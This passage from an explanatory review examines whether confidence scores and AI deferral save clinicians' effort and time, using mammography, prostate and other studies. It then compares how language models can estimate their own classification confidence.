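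Li and Steyvers's results fit part of this theory. Their participants easily learned scores that were too high or too low but in the right order, and many failed when the order was reversed. But the participants had no opinion about the dots, so the experiment could not test the harder situation in the table, where the scores are in the right order overall but in the wrong order for the patients a doctor is worried about.

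## Does uncertainty information save mental effort or cost it?

A confidence score that leaves accuracy unchanged can still be worth showing if it saves mental effort. A radiologist who reaches the same diagnoses with less strain may give the last scan of the day as much care as the first. But reading the score also takes effort. Psychologists call the mental effort a task demands cognitive load, and they distinguish three kinds. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured them with a questionnaire in *Agentic Path Maps*.

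Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task, such as telling a faint tumour from scar tissue. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as a colour scale that the radiologist has to decode. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, such as working out which scans the classifier tends to misread. A lower total load is not always better, because a display that lets people stop thinking also removes germane load. Germane load is the newest of the three concepts, and psychologists are still refining the theory.

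### Questionnaires and stopwatches

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is a widely used questionnaire. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. A typical item, in the version that *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used, is "How mentally demanding was the task?", with a slider from 0 to 20. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), making a negotiation on a computer more complex raised every scale except physical demand. Averaging the six scales can hide a change in one of them. If mental demand rises by six points and the others stay the same, the average rises by one. People also usually fill in the questionnaire after a whole block of cases, so it can't show which cases took the effort.

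A single difficulty rating, from "very easy" to "very difficult", is quick enough to collect after every case. But it combines the difficulty of the case with the difficulty of using the display. Someone who accepts the classifier's answer without looking at the scan can also honestly rate the case as easy.

Researchers can measure response time without asking participants questions, but it is hard to interpret. People may respond slowly because they are checking carefully or because the display confuses them, and quickly because they are efficient or careless. Response time is therefore weak evidence of a display's value unless researchers also check whether the decisions were right.

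### A guide to where to look, and one more thing to read

Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each of 100 scans, or 50 minutes in all. Reading a confidence score takes three seconds per scan, which adds five minutes. If high scores let the radiologist spend ten seconds less on 70 of the scans, that saves nearly 12 minutes, for a net gain of almost seven. If the radiologist doesn't know what to make of the score and checks everything as before, the five minutes are simply lost. In general, the score saves time if

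$$\text{share of cases shortened} \times \text{seconds saved on each} > \text{seconds needed to read the score}$$

The saving comes from checking less, so it is safe only if few of the classifier's mistakes are among those 70 scans.

Interpreting uncertainty information can take a lot of mental effort. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up shift plans. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many nurses would be absent. In some versions, a shaded band around each forecast showed its uncertainty, and an information button opened an explanation.

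Participants were nearly perfect at finding the days that needed a change of plan, with or without the bands. But when they named the days with the most certain forecast of care needs, only 41% of their answers were right on average. When they named the days with the least certain forecast of absences, 25% were right. Their confidence in their own decisions fell from 5.0 without the bands to 3.9 with them, on a seven-point scale.

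Lower confidence may be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but people who misread the bands can't have become more cautious specifically on the days when the forecast was more uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues didn't measure mental load directly, and a band around a forecast is probably harder to read than a percentage beside a diagnosis. In another part of the study, they tracked where people looked while judging the tool's staffing advice. Adding short explanations raised the typical share of viewing time spent on the advice from 19% to 24% and cut the share spent on the shift plan from 71% to 64%. Extra information can therefore take attention away from the case itself.

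A plain confidence score seems to take less mental effort to use than some other information a system can show. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), people sorting security alerts reported less workload on the NASA-TLX with only a confidence score than with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the system's answer. But their trust matched the system's reliability better with the counterfactuals. The study compared kinds of display, so it doesn't show whether a score takes more effort than no score.

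*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared how complex people rated the system before and after using such aids to plan diabetic meals. The rating did not change significantly for people who saw confidence levels (5.8 before and 6.1 after), but it rose from 5.1 to 5.8 for those who saw text explanations. With 18 people in each group, the difference between those two increases could easily be due to chance.

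### Does high confidence make a case easier?

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, looked for reduced mental effort in individual decisions. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, each described by 11 facts. One group had no help, while the other five saw an AI system's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four of these five groups also got an explanation. After each application, people rated its difficulty from 1 to 7. The ratings were about 0.4 points lower when the system's confidence was high.

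An additional analysis found that people were also more accurate on the high-confidence applications. The results for each application show that this gain depended on the advice being right:

| The system's advice | Applications | People's average accuracy | Average difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 3.1–3.3 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 3.7–3.8 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 21% | 3.3–3.4 |
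| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 28% | 3.5 |

People found the two applications with confidently wrong advice almost as easy as those with confidently right advice. They got about four in five decisions on those two applications wrong, so finding a decision easy did not indicate that it was good.

The difficulty of the applications could explain the whole effect on load. The confidence scores came from a real model, which is probably most confident about applications that people also find clear-cut. All four high-confidence applications had lower difficulty ratings than all four low-confidence ones. If confidence and difficulty were unrelated, this would happen only once in 70 times, so the link is probably real. But the ratings don't show whether seeing the confidence score made the decision feel easier or the application was already easier.

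Data from the group without AI help could settle this. If people in that group also found the high-confidence applications easier, the display can't be the reason. But the published averages for each application appear to cover only the 240 people who saw the advice. A better test would be to show some people an application with a high confidence score and others the same application with a low one.

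The scores may also have caused some of the effort. Cau and Spano calculated them from entropy, and the low ones ranged from 9% to 43%. With only two possible answers, the one the model favours always has a probability of at least 50%. Anyone who read a score of 9% as the probability that the model was right would have chosen the other answer.

### Uncertainty maps and faster reviews

There is clearer evidence that uncertainty information saves time when people review a model's outlines on medical scans. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians reviewed 30 spinal scans on which a model had outlined the diseased area. For half of the scans, they also saw a coloured map of where the model was uncertain. Reviews took an average of 38.6 seconds with the map, about 15% less than the 45.2 seconds without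 it. Trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale with the map, and it rose most among the least experienced physicians.

This task is segmentation, in which a model decides for every pixel whether it belongs to the diseased area. The uncertainty comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which can also be used with a classifier, but here it is displayed as a map that shows the physician where in the image to look. A percentage beside a diagnosis can only indicate which scans deserve a longer look. The result supports the claim that uncertainty can direct attention, but the 15% is not a good estimate of what a classifier's confidence score would save.

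The experiment also doesn't show that the faster reviews were as good, because Duan and colleagues didn't measure whether the physicians judged the outlines correctly. The physicians rated the outlines higher when the map was present (3.7 against 3.4), although the same model drew them all. Ideally, the map would raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones. The researchers deliberately included ten scans with poor outlines, but they report only the average change in trust. The map marked the faulty region in four of the five most obvious failures.

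### Seeing several answers

Another way to convey uncertainty is to show people several answers and let them see how much the answers agree. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 participants see either one answer from the language model GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question. They found no significant difference on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, even though reading several answers should take more effort than reading one.

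Swoopes and colleagues leave open the possibility that nine extra answers add mental effort. They suggest that people may not have read all ten closely and that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. Each person also considered the same question in every version of the test, so they had already worked through it by the later versions.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did find that uncertainty information added mental effort. They asked 48 people to estimate a statistical relationship, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, before and after seeing an AI system's analysis. People saw either one analysis with an extreme result, or three or nine analyses based on different reasonable choices. They took about 138 seconds longer to review several analyses than one. Seeing several also raised intrinsic load by 0.67 and extraneous load by 0.41 on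 nine-point scales. The estimated rise in germane load was 0.18, but its uncertainty range included zero.

The extra effort did help, because people moved less far towards the extreme result. The rise in intrinsic load is odd, since the question was equally complex in both versions. People may have counted the extra analyses as part of the task, or they may be unable to separate the kinds of load as neatly as is possible in theory. Comparing statistical analyses is also much slower than glancing at a list of two or three candidate diagnoses, so a classifier's prediction sets would probably take less time.

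### Deferral leaves the slow cases

Deferral should save effort more directly, because people never see most of the cases. But the ones they do see are harder than average. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans that take a radiologist 30 seconds each on average, or 30,000 seconds in total. A classifier decides 800 and defers 200, and the deferred scans take 90 seconds each. The radiologist then works for 18,000 seconds, which saves 40% of the time. A hospital that counted scans instead of minutes would report a saving of 80%. The general formula is

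$$\text{share of time saved} = 1 - \text{share of cases deferred} \times \frac{\text{average time for a deferred case}}{\text{average time for all cases}}$$

The 800 scans that the classifier now handles took the radiologist only 15 seconds each, and these easy scans used to break up the day. Five hours of only difficult scans may be more tiring than five hours of the original mixture, even though the total time has fallen. If the hospital fills the freed time with more deferred scans, the radiologist will read 333 difficult scans a day instead of 200.

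Estimates of the time saved depend on the mix of easy and difficult cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti into those with and without animals. The system defers about 1,000 of 109,000 images a month to people, which by the paper's estimate takes them three hours instead of 302. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for every image, but the paper's own figures are five to ten seconds for a difficult image and one second for an easy one. If the images that the system handles itself take one second each, people would need about 33 hours to sort the full set. The system would then save 30 hours a month rather than 299, which is still more than 90% of the time because it defers so few images.

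### Telling people that the system deferred

These calculations assume that a person takes as long over a deferred case as over the same case without a classifier. Knowing that the system has deferred might change that. Bondi and colleagues tested how such knowledge affects accuracy by showing 198 people 80 images that their system had deferred. They varied whether people learned of the deferral and whether they saw the system's uncertain prediction. The two figures marked "about" follow from the published averages:

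| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Telling people about the deferral made them more accurate, but showing them the prediction made them less accurate. The researchers had chosen the images so that half of the predictions were wrong. When people saw only the prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than right ones raised it, probably because people already agreed with most of the right ones.

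Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder once they knew an image was difficult. If so, the message improved accuracy by increasing effort, but the researchers measured neither effort nor time. In the hospital example, if the message made the radiologist spend 30 seconds longer on each deferred scan, the time saved would fall from 40% to 20%.

The same kind of message had a worse effect on doctors and other clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 of them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI system rated how likely each cause was. For one group, it replaced ratings that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". For those causes, clinicians missed a needed treatment 42% of the time,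 compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Clinicians who saw the misleading ratings missed about as many needed treatments (41%) and gave more unnecessary ones.

The result may differ from the wildlife study's because the system still rated the other possible causes of the patient's condition. When it gave no rating for one cause, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a missing rating didn't mean this. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, missed treatments rose by only two percentage points.

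Jabbour and colleagues also asked clinicians to rate each case's difficulty from 1 to 4. The average rating rose from 1.17 without the system to 1.27 when it deferred. This is weak evidence of extra effort, because the cases without the system always came first and clinicians may have been tiring. Both averages are close to "not at all difficult", although clinicians working alone got 38% of these treatment decisions wrong.

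In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether phrases came from descriptions of laptops or jackets. A simulated system suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", it gave one group the right label, gave another the wrong label and abstained for the third. People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the system suggested the right label, 69% when it abstained and 42% when it suggested the wrong one.

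These figures imply a rough rule for when to abstain. If a share $a$ of the suggestions on ambiguous phrases is right, people's expected accuracy is $0.76a + 0.42(1-a)$. This exceeds 69% only when $a$ is above about 79%, so a system that is right less often than that on ambiguous phrases would do better to abstain. The calculation assumes that mixing right and wrong suggestions doesn't change how people respond to each, which Papenmeier and colleagues didn't test.

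People's ratings of the three systems' competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. This is only mildly reassuring about abstention. People rated the system that mislabelled every ambiguous phrase as highly as the one that labelled them all correctly, presumably because nobody told them the right answers.

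## What has deferral achieved in medical screening and diagnosis?

Breast cancer screening provides the largest real tests of deferral. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), although they find cancer in only about six women per 1,000. A classifier that could reliably identify clearly normal mammograms would save them much of this work.

### One scan from start to finish

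Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists, from a total of 119, read each scan independently. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remained, the site recalled the woman for further tests.

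An AI system called Vara MG gave every scan a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). For radiologists who used the system's viewing software, the next step depended on the score:

- **Low score:** the scan had a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. This happened to 59% of scans in the group read with AI.
- **Middling score:** the system displayed no prediction, and the radiologist read the scan as usual.
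- **High score (the top 1.5%):** the system displayed nothing at first. If the radiologist called the scan unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the worrying region and asked them to reconsider.

Radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged "normal", so the system never decided a case alone. Because the alert was delayed, radiologists also formed their own opinion before seeing the system's output.

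The AI group included the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The safety net showed an alert for 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist may have spotted some independently. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the scans tagged "normal".

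After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with a "normal" tag, 30 seconds for scans with no prediction and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. The researchers could measure times only in the AI software, and scans with a "normal" tag are probably quicker to read anyway, so these figures don't show how much time the tag saved.

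### What the radiologists' choice leaves open

In this observational study, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly for its better zoom functions. This put more of the suspicious scans in the control group.

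Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the scans. They estimated the probability that a scan would be in the AI group, given which two radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. Suppose a pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 scans with a "normal" tag. Each of the 90 then gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so both groups count equally.

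Without the correction, 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and there were 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting, which accounts only for the pair of radiologists and the "normal" tag. If a radiologist opened an untagged scan, saw something difficult and switched software, the weighting would not correct for that. This could make the recall rate with AI look too low, and could also hide some of the gain in detection. A check using a placebo in place of the AI found a difference in detection of only 0.8%, close to the zero expected, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. Some bias could remain, though it would have to be fairly large to explain the whole gain in detection.

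Detecting more cancers also does not necessarily improve health. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and might never have become dangerous. The detection rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. It will take years of follow-up to learn whether the earlier diagnoses prevented later cancers or led to unnecessary treatment.

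### Risk of disease and risk of error

Vara's score measures how suspicious a scan looks, which is a risk of disease. The probability that the classifier is wrong is a different quantity, as these three invented scans show:

| | Chance of cancer | Most likely answer | Chance that this answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.1% | Healthy | 0.1% |
| Scan B | 45% | Healthy | 45% |
| Scan C | 97% | Cancer | 3% |

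Scan C has the highest risk of disease, but scan B has the highest risk of error. The two risks are equal whenever the answer is "healthy", as it nearly always is in screening, which is probably why people confuse them there. They differ for scans that probably show cancer.

A disease score with a threshold at each end can still serve as a rough measure of certainty, and Eisemann and colleagues describe their system as making confident predictions at both ends. But the high-end predictions were often wrong if read as diagnoses of cancer. The safety-net threshold picked out 3,959 scans in the AI group, where screening found 1,679 cancers in total. Even if all of those cancers were among the 3,959 scans, "cancer" would have been the right answer for only 42% of them, leaving aside any cancers that screening missed. The alert was still useful because a missed cancer does much more harm than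 a second look.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues instead gave their system separate outputs for the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how they tested it on old Dutch scans. When the system was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman, and otherwise two radiologists read the scan. It was certain about 38% of scans. Cancer was about as common among these (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), so "certain" clearly did not mean "low risk". The system was also much better at separating cancers from healthy scans when it was certain, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.87. (Here AUROC is the chance that a random scan with cancer gets a higher score than a random scan without.)

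Overall detection and recall rates stayed almost the same as with two radiologists. The system alone would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, and it would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. These results come from replaying past decisions, and Verboom called for a prospective trial.

### Ruling out prostate scans

*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) compared two uncertainty measures on 1,612 prostate MRI scans from three hospitals. Fifteen networks each estimated the probability of significant cancer. One measure treated a scan as more certain the further the average estimate was from 50%. The other treated a scan as more certain the smaller the spread of the 15 estimates.

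These measures can give conflicting results. For one patient, the average was 70%, which implies a 30% chance of error, but the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, low enough at two of the three hospitals' thresholds for the AI system to decide alone. The standard deviation reflects only how much the networks' outputs differ, so it can be small even when all the outputs are near 50%.

| | Share of scans rated certain (average / spread) | AUROC on those scans (average / spread) | Readings saved using spread |
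|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 67% / 33% | 0.72 / 0.72 | 20% |
| Hospital B | 66% / 34% | 0.68 / 0.78 | 10% |
| Hospital C | 63% / 31% | 0.91 / 0.95 | None |

The spread looks slightly better, but none of the differences in AUROC was statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven, because only half as many scans counted as certain under the spread. A fairer test would have compared the measures on equal shares of scans.

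Fransen and colleagues give no count of missed cancers for the new workflow. They required it to find at least the same share of cancers as the radiologists, who found 83% at hospital A and 86% at hospital B. At those rates, the radiologists would have missed about 30 of 175 cancers at A and 25 of 181 at B.

The reduction in readings came with more false alarms. The savings in the table depend on hospitals accepting a specificity (the share of scans without significant cancer that are correctly cleared) ten percentage points lower than the radiologists'. At hospital A, this would save 138 readings but could cause about 51 more false alarms, some of which would lead to biopsies. When the limit was five points, no hospital's result was statistically significant.

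The test may have been unfair to the AI system. Patients whose scans looked clear to the radiologist had no biopsy, and the study counted them as healthy. If the system spotted a cancer that the radiologist had overlooked, this would count as a false alarm.

### CoDoC and what followed

In the best-known earlier simulation, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Google researchers tested CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues explain in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, how CoDoC uses a classifier's disease score to choose between the classifier and clinicians. For each past case, it needs the classifier's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.

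Suppose the classifier gave 1,000 past scans scores near 0.3 and labelled them all healthy. Ten of these women had cancer, and clinicians caught seven of them but also recalled 40 healthy women. Deferring such scans would find seven more cancers but also cause 40 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if finding one cancer matters more than avoiding about six false alarms. CoDoC makes this comparison at every score. It also smooths the data across neighbouring scores, because the British data used to fit it included only 243 cancers, and many different thresholds would have fitted those data equally well.

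On past scans from 25,856 British women, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading and needed 66% fewer readings. The preprint also reports 25% fewer false alarms, although the reduction calculated from its rounded specificities (96.9% against 96.1%) is closer to 21%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial classifiers. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule for deferring based on the classifier's score could have significantly improved the results.

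Google DeepMind (2023) described these as "hypothetical medical settings". A later study of Google's mammography system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), simulated a simpler arrangement in which the AI system replaces the second reader, and estimated that this would cut reading time by 32%. The researchers also ran the system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the system needed new thresholds, which testing on the old scans alone would not have revealed.

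### Why a simulation can mislead

In all these simulations, when the system defers a scan, the researchers look up what the radiologist decided years ago and assume the decision would be the same in the new workflow.

There are good reasons to doubt this. In the German AI group, the radiologists found one cancer in every 155 scans. If they had stopped reading the scans with a "normal" tag, they would have found one in every 64 scans they read. They might then have searched harder, recalled women more readily, or tired sooner because the easy scans were gone. Knowing that the system had not cleared a scan could also affect their judgement, as it did for the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues.

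Eisemann and colleagues simulated this arrangement with their own data. They treated scans tagged "normal" as if no one had read them and left the decisions on the other scans unchanged. This removed 57% of the readings. Based on the study's average reading times (39 seconds with the tag and 67 without), it would save about 43% of reading time. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. But the simulation could only reduce recalls in the AI group, because it removed those from scans tagged "normal" and could not add any to the rest.

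Old records also leave out cancers that nobody found at the time. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) used Norwegian data that included interval cancers, which appear between two screening rounds. The 70% of scans with the lowest AI scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but 34.5% of the interval cancers, or 9.4% of all the cancers combined. Radiologists had missed the interval cancers too, so leaving these scans unread might miss few more cancers than current practice does. But a study that counts only the cancers radiologists found will underestimate how often a "normal" result is wrong.

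In a simulation with ovarian ultrasound images, Konuk and colleagues found that sending more cases to doctors raised the combined accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. They located the best point using the test results themselves, so a hospital that had to choose its threshold in advance would probably do less well. They acknowledge that properly assessing many workflows requires either new data on people's decisions or a reliable simulation of those decisions.

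### Trials in which a score sets the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial did collect new decisions, randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the system rated each scan from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The score measures risk of disease, so a scan with an obvious tumour gets two readers even though the system is unlikely to be wrong about it.

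According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the trial reduced the number of readings by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which address the question the German study could not answer. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. This met the trial's standard for being no worse (at most 20% more) but doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

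This trial is much stronger evidence than any simulation, but it does not isolate the effect of the triage. The radiologists saw the risk scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. The marks may have led to the extra detections, while the triage reduced the workload. Every scan was still read by at least one radiologist, so the trial does not show that it would be safe to leave any unread.

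A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by letting the system label low-risk scans normal without any human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The prospective, non-randomised trial compared this workflow with standard reading of the same women's scans. The abstract on cancer.fr reports that radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with AI and that cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the recall rate was 14.8% higher and failed the trial's test for being no worse than with standard reading.

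The German simulation, which also left low-scoring scans unread, had predicted 15% fewer recalls. The Spanish result shows that recalls can rise in practice when radiologists read only the riskier scans and have AI support. It does not prove the simulation wrong, because the two studies used different thresholds in different countries.

A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether AI tools improve early detection.

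## Can a language model say how likely its classification is to be wrong?

A general language model, such as those behind chatbots, can classify without training for the task. Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients' messages into three classes: appointment, prescription and symptoms. The clinic can put each message and the list of classes into a prompt and read the class from the model's reply. The model writes this reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary, but these are probabilities of tokens, not of classes.

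The difference matters because different wordings can express the same class. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice question in which two options are synonyms. A sensible model would split its probability between them, so each would look less likely than it should. The clinic's model might likewise split its probability between "prescription" and "medication".

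Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token is then not the probability of the final answer. Reading the probability after the reasoning may not help either, because if the reasoning favors "prescription", that word is likely to come next even if the reasoning is bad.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models through online services, and none of the services returned usable ones.

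### Four sources of confidence

**The probability of the label token.** Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, avoid the problem of synonyms by giving each class a letter and telling the model to reply with the letter alone. They take the probabilities of the valid letters, ignoring all other tokens, and rescale them to add up to 100%. This method requires access to the probabilities, and the model must answer without reasoning first. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that the order and wording of the options can also bias the result. A developer can correct for this by running the prompt with an empty message and, if the model still favours B, discounting B by that amount.

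The developer can ask the model for a class and its confidence as a percentage, which works with any service. The stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. In an experiment on Google's Gemma, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the network's internal activity explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence after accounting for token probabilities.

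**Agreement across repeated answers.** The developer runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and uses the share of answers that give the most common class as the confidence score. Without randomness, every answer is the same and the score is always 100%. If the model answers with a single letter and the sampling follows its probabilities exactly, the score only approximates the token probability and takes several times as much computation. Agreement is more informative when the model reasons before answering, because different lines of reasoning may lead to different classes. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 100%.

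As with any other classifier, the developer can train a small second model to predict whether an answer is correct, using answers marked right or wrong. The second model's input can be the language model's internal features or, if the provider hides those, features that another model computes from the same text.

The four differ on this invented message: "My tablets ran out on Monday and I've been dizzy since." The model labels it "prescription".

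| Source | What the clinic observes | Confidence in "prescription" |
|---|---|---|
| Label token | Probabilities of 57% for prescription, 35% for symptoms, 3% for appointment and 5% for other text | 57/95 = 60% |
| Stated percentage | The model writes "95" | 95% |
| Agreement | Eight of ten reasoned answers are "prescription" | 80% |
| Trained predictor | The model was often wrong on graded messages that mention both a medicine and a symptom | 45% |

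If the clinic defers every message with a confidence below 70% to a nurse, the nurse will see this one under two of the four methods. To find out which method works best, the clinic has to test all four on a few hundred past messages whose correct classes are known.

### How the sources compare

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared several such scores on four datasets covering film reviews, shopping searches and question topics. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model, with cost relative to asking for the class alone.

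| Source | AUROC for errors | Calibration error (ECE) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated percentage | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated percentages for the two likeliest classes | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Agreement of four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average stated percentage over four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

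None of these scores was good at finding errors, and agreement was the worst even though it cost four times as much as a plain answer. Random numbers had a lower calibration error than all but one of the real scores, which is another reason not to judge a score by its calibration error alone.

Stated percentages also take very few values. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different numbers and gave 95% for more than half of its answers. A developer could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the reviews, but the next available threshold rejected 39.7%. Measuring agreement among four repeated answers has the same problem, because four answers can only agree in a few ways. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this had distorted earlier comparisons. Agreement ranks first of five methods if researchers draw straight lines between the few real thresholds on an accuracy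 curve, but last if they use only the real thresholds.

Their remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits. Suppose the model writes "95", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9, a 20% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 7, while the second had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The score becomes the average, 86 + 4 = 90%. This method gave at least 630 different scores on each dataset, and the developer could now reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by rejecting 28.1% of them. The ranking of errors hardly improved (an AUROC of 0.670), and the method needs the token probabilities that many services hide.

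Other studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated percentages are better, partly because they measure token probability differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability under different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer, it reached 0.757. The main tests used small models, and most questions had short free-text answers, so the size of the effect may differ for a fixed list of classes.

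### Learning from a thousand graded answers

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that asking a model for its confidence was not enough, and that developers should train an estimator on graded answers. They used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. On the multiple-choice version, a small network using the language model's internal features was enough to beat the label-token probability, the stated percentage and agreement.

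About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and were almost as useful as 20,000. This result comes from a version of the test without answer options, where slightly adjusting the language model itself also helped. A task with fixed classes may therefore need a different number.

An estimator built on the model Mistral 7B ranked the answers of another model, LLaMA-2 7B, better than an estimator built on LLaMA-2 did, so the estimators were not relying on a model's special knowledge of itself. A clinic could therefore use an open model to predict the errors of a closed one. The estimators worked partly by recognising difficult questions. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, the estimator still worked surprisingly well, though clearly worse than before.

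Kapoor and colleagues also had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with Mistral's answers and a confidence score. People agreed with the model more often when the trained estimator gave a high score, but they didn't respond to random scores. The scores mainly helped the weakest participants and improved average accuracy less. Kapoor and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### How well the models of 2026 do

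Some newer models state their confidence much better than the models of 2024 did. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

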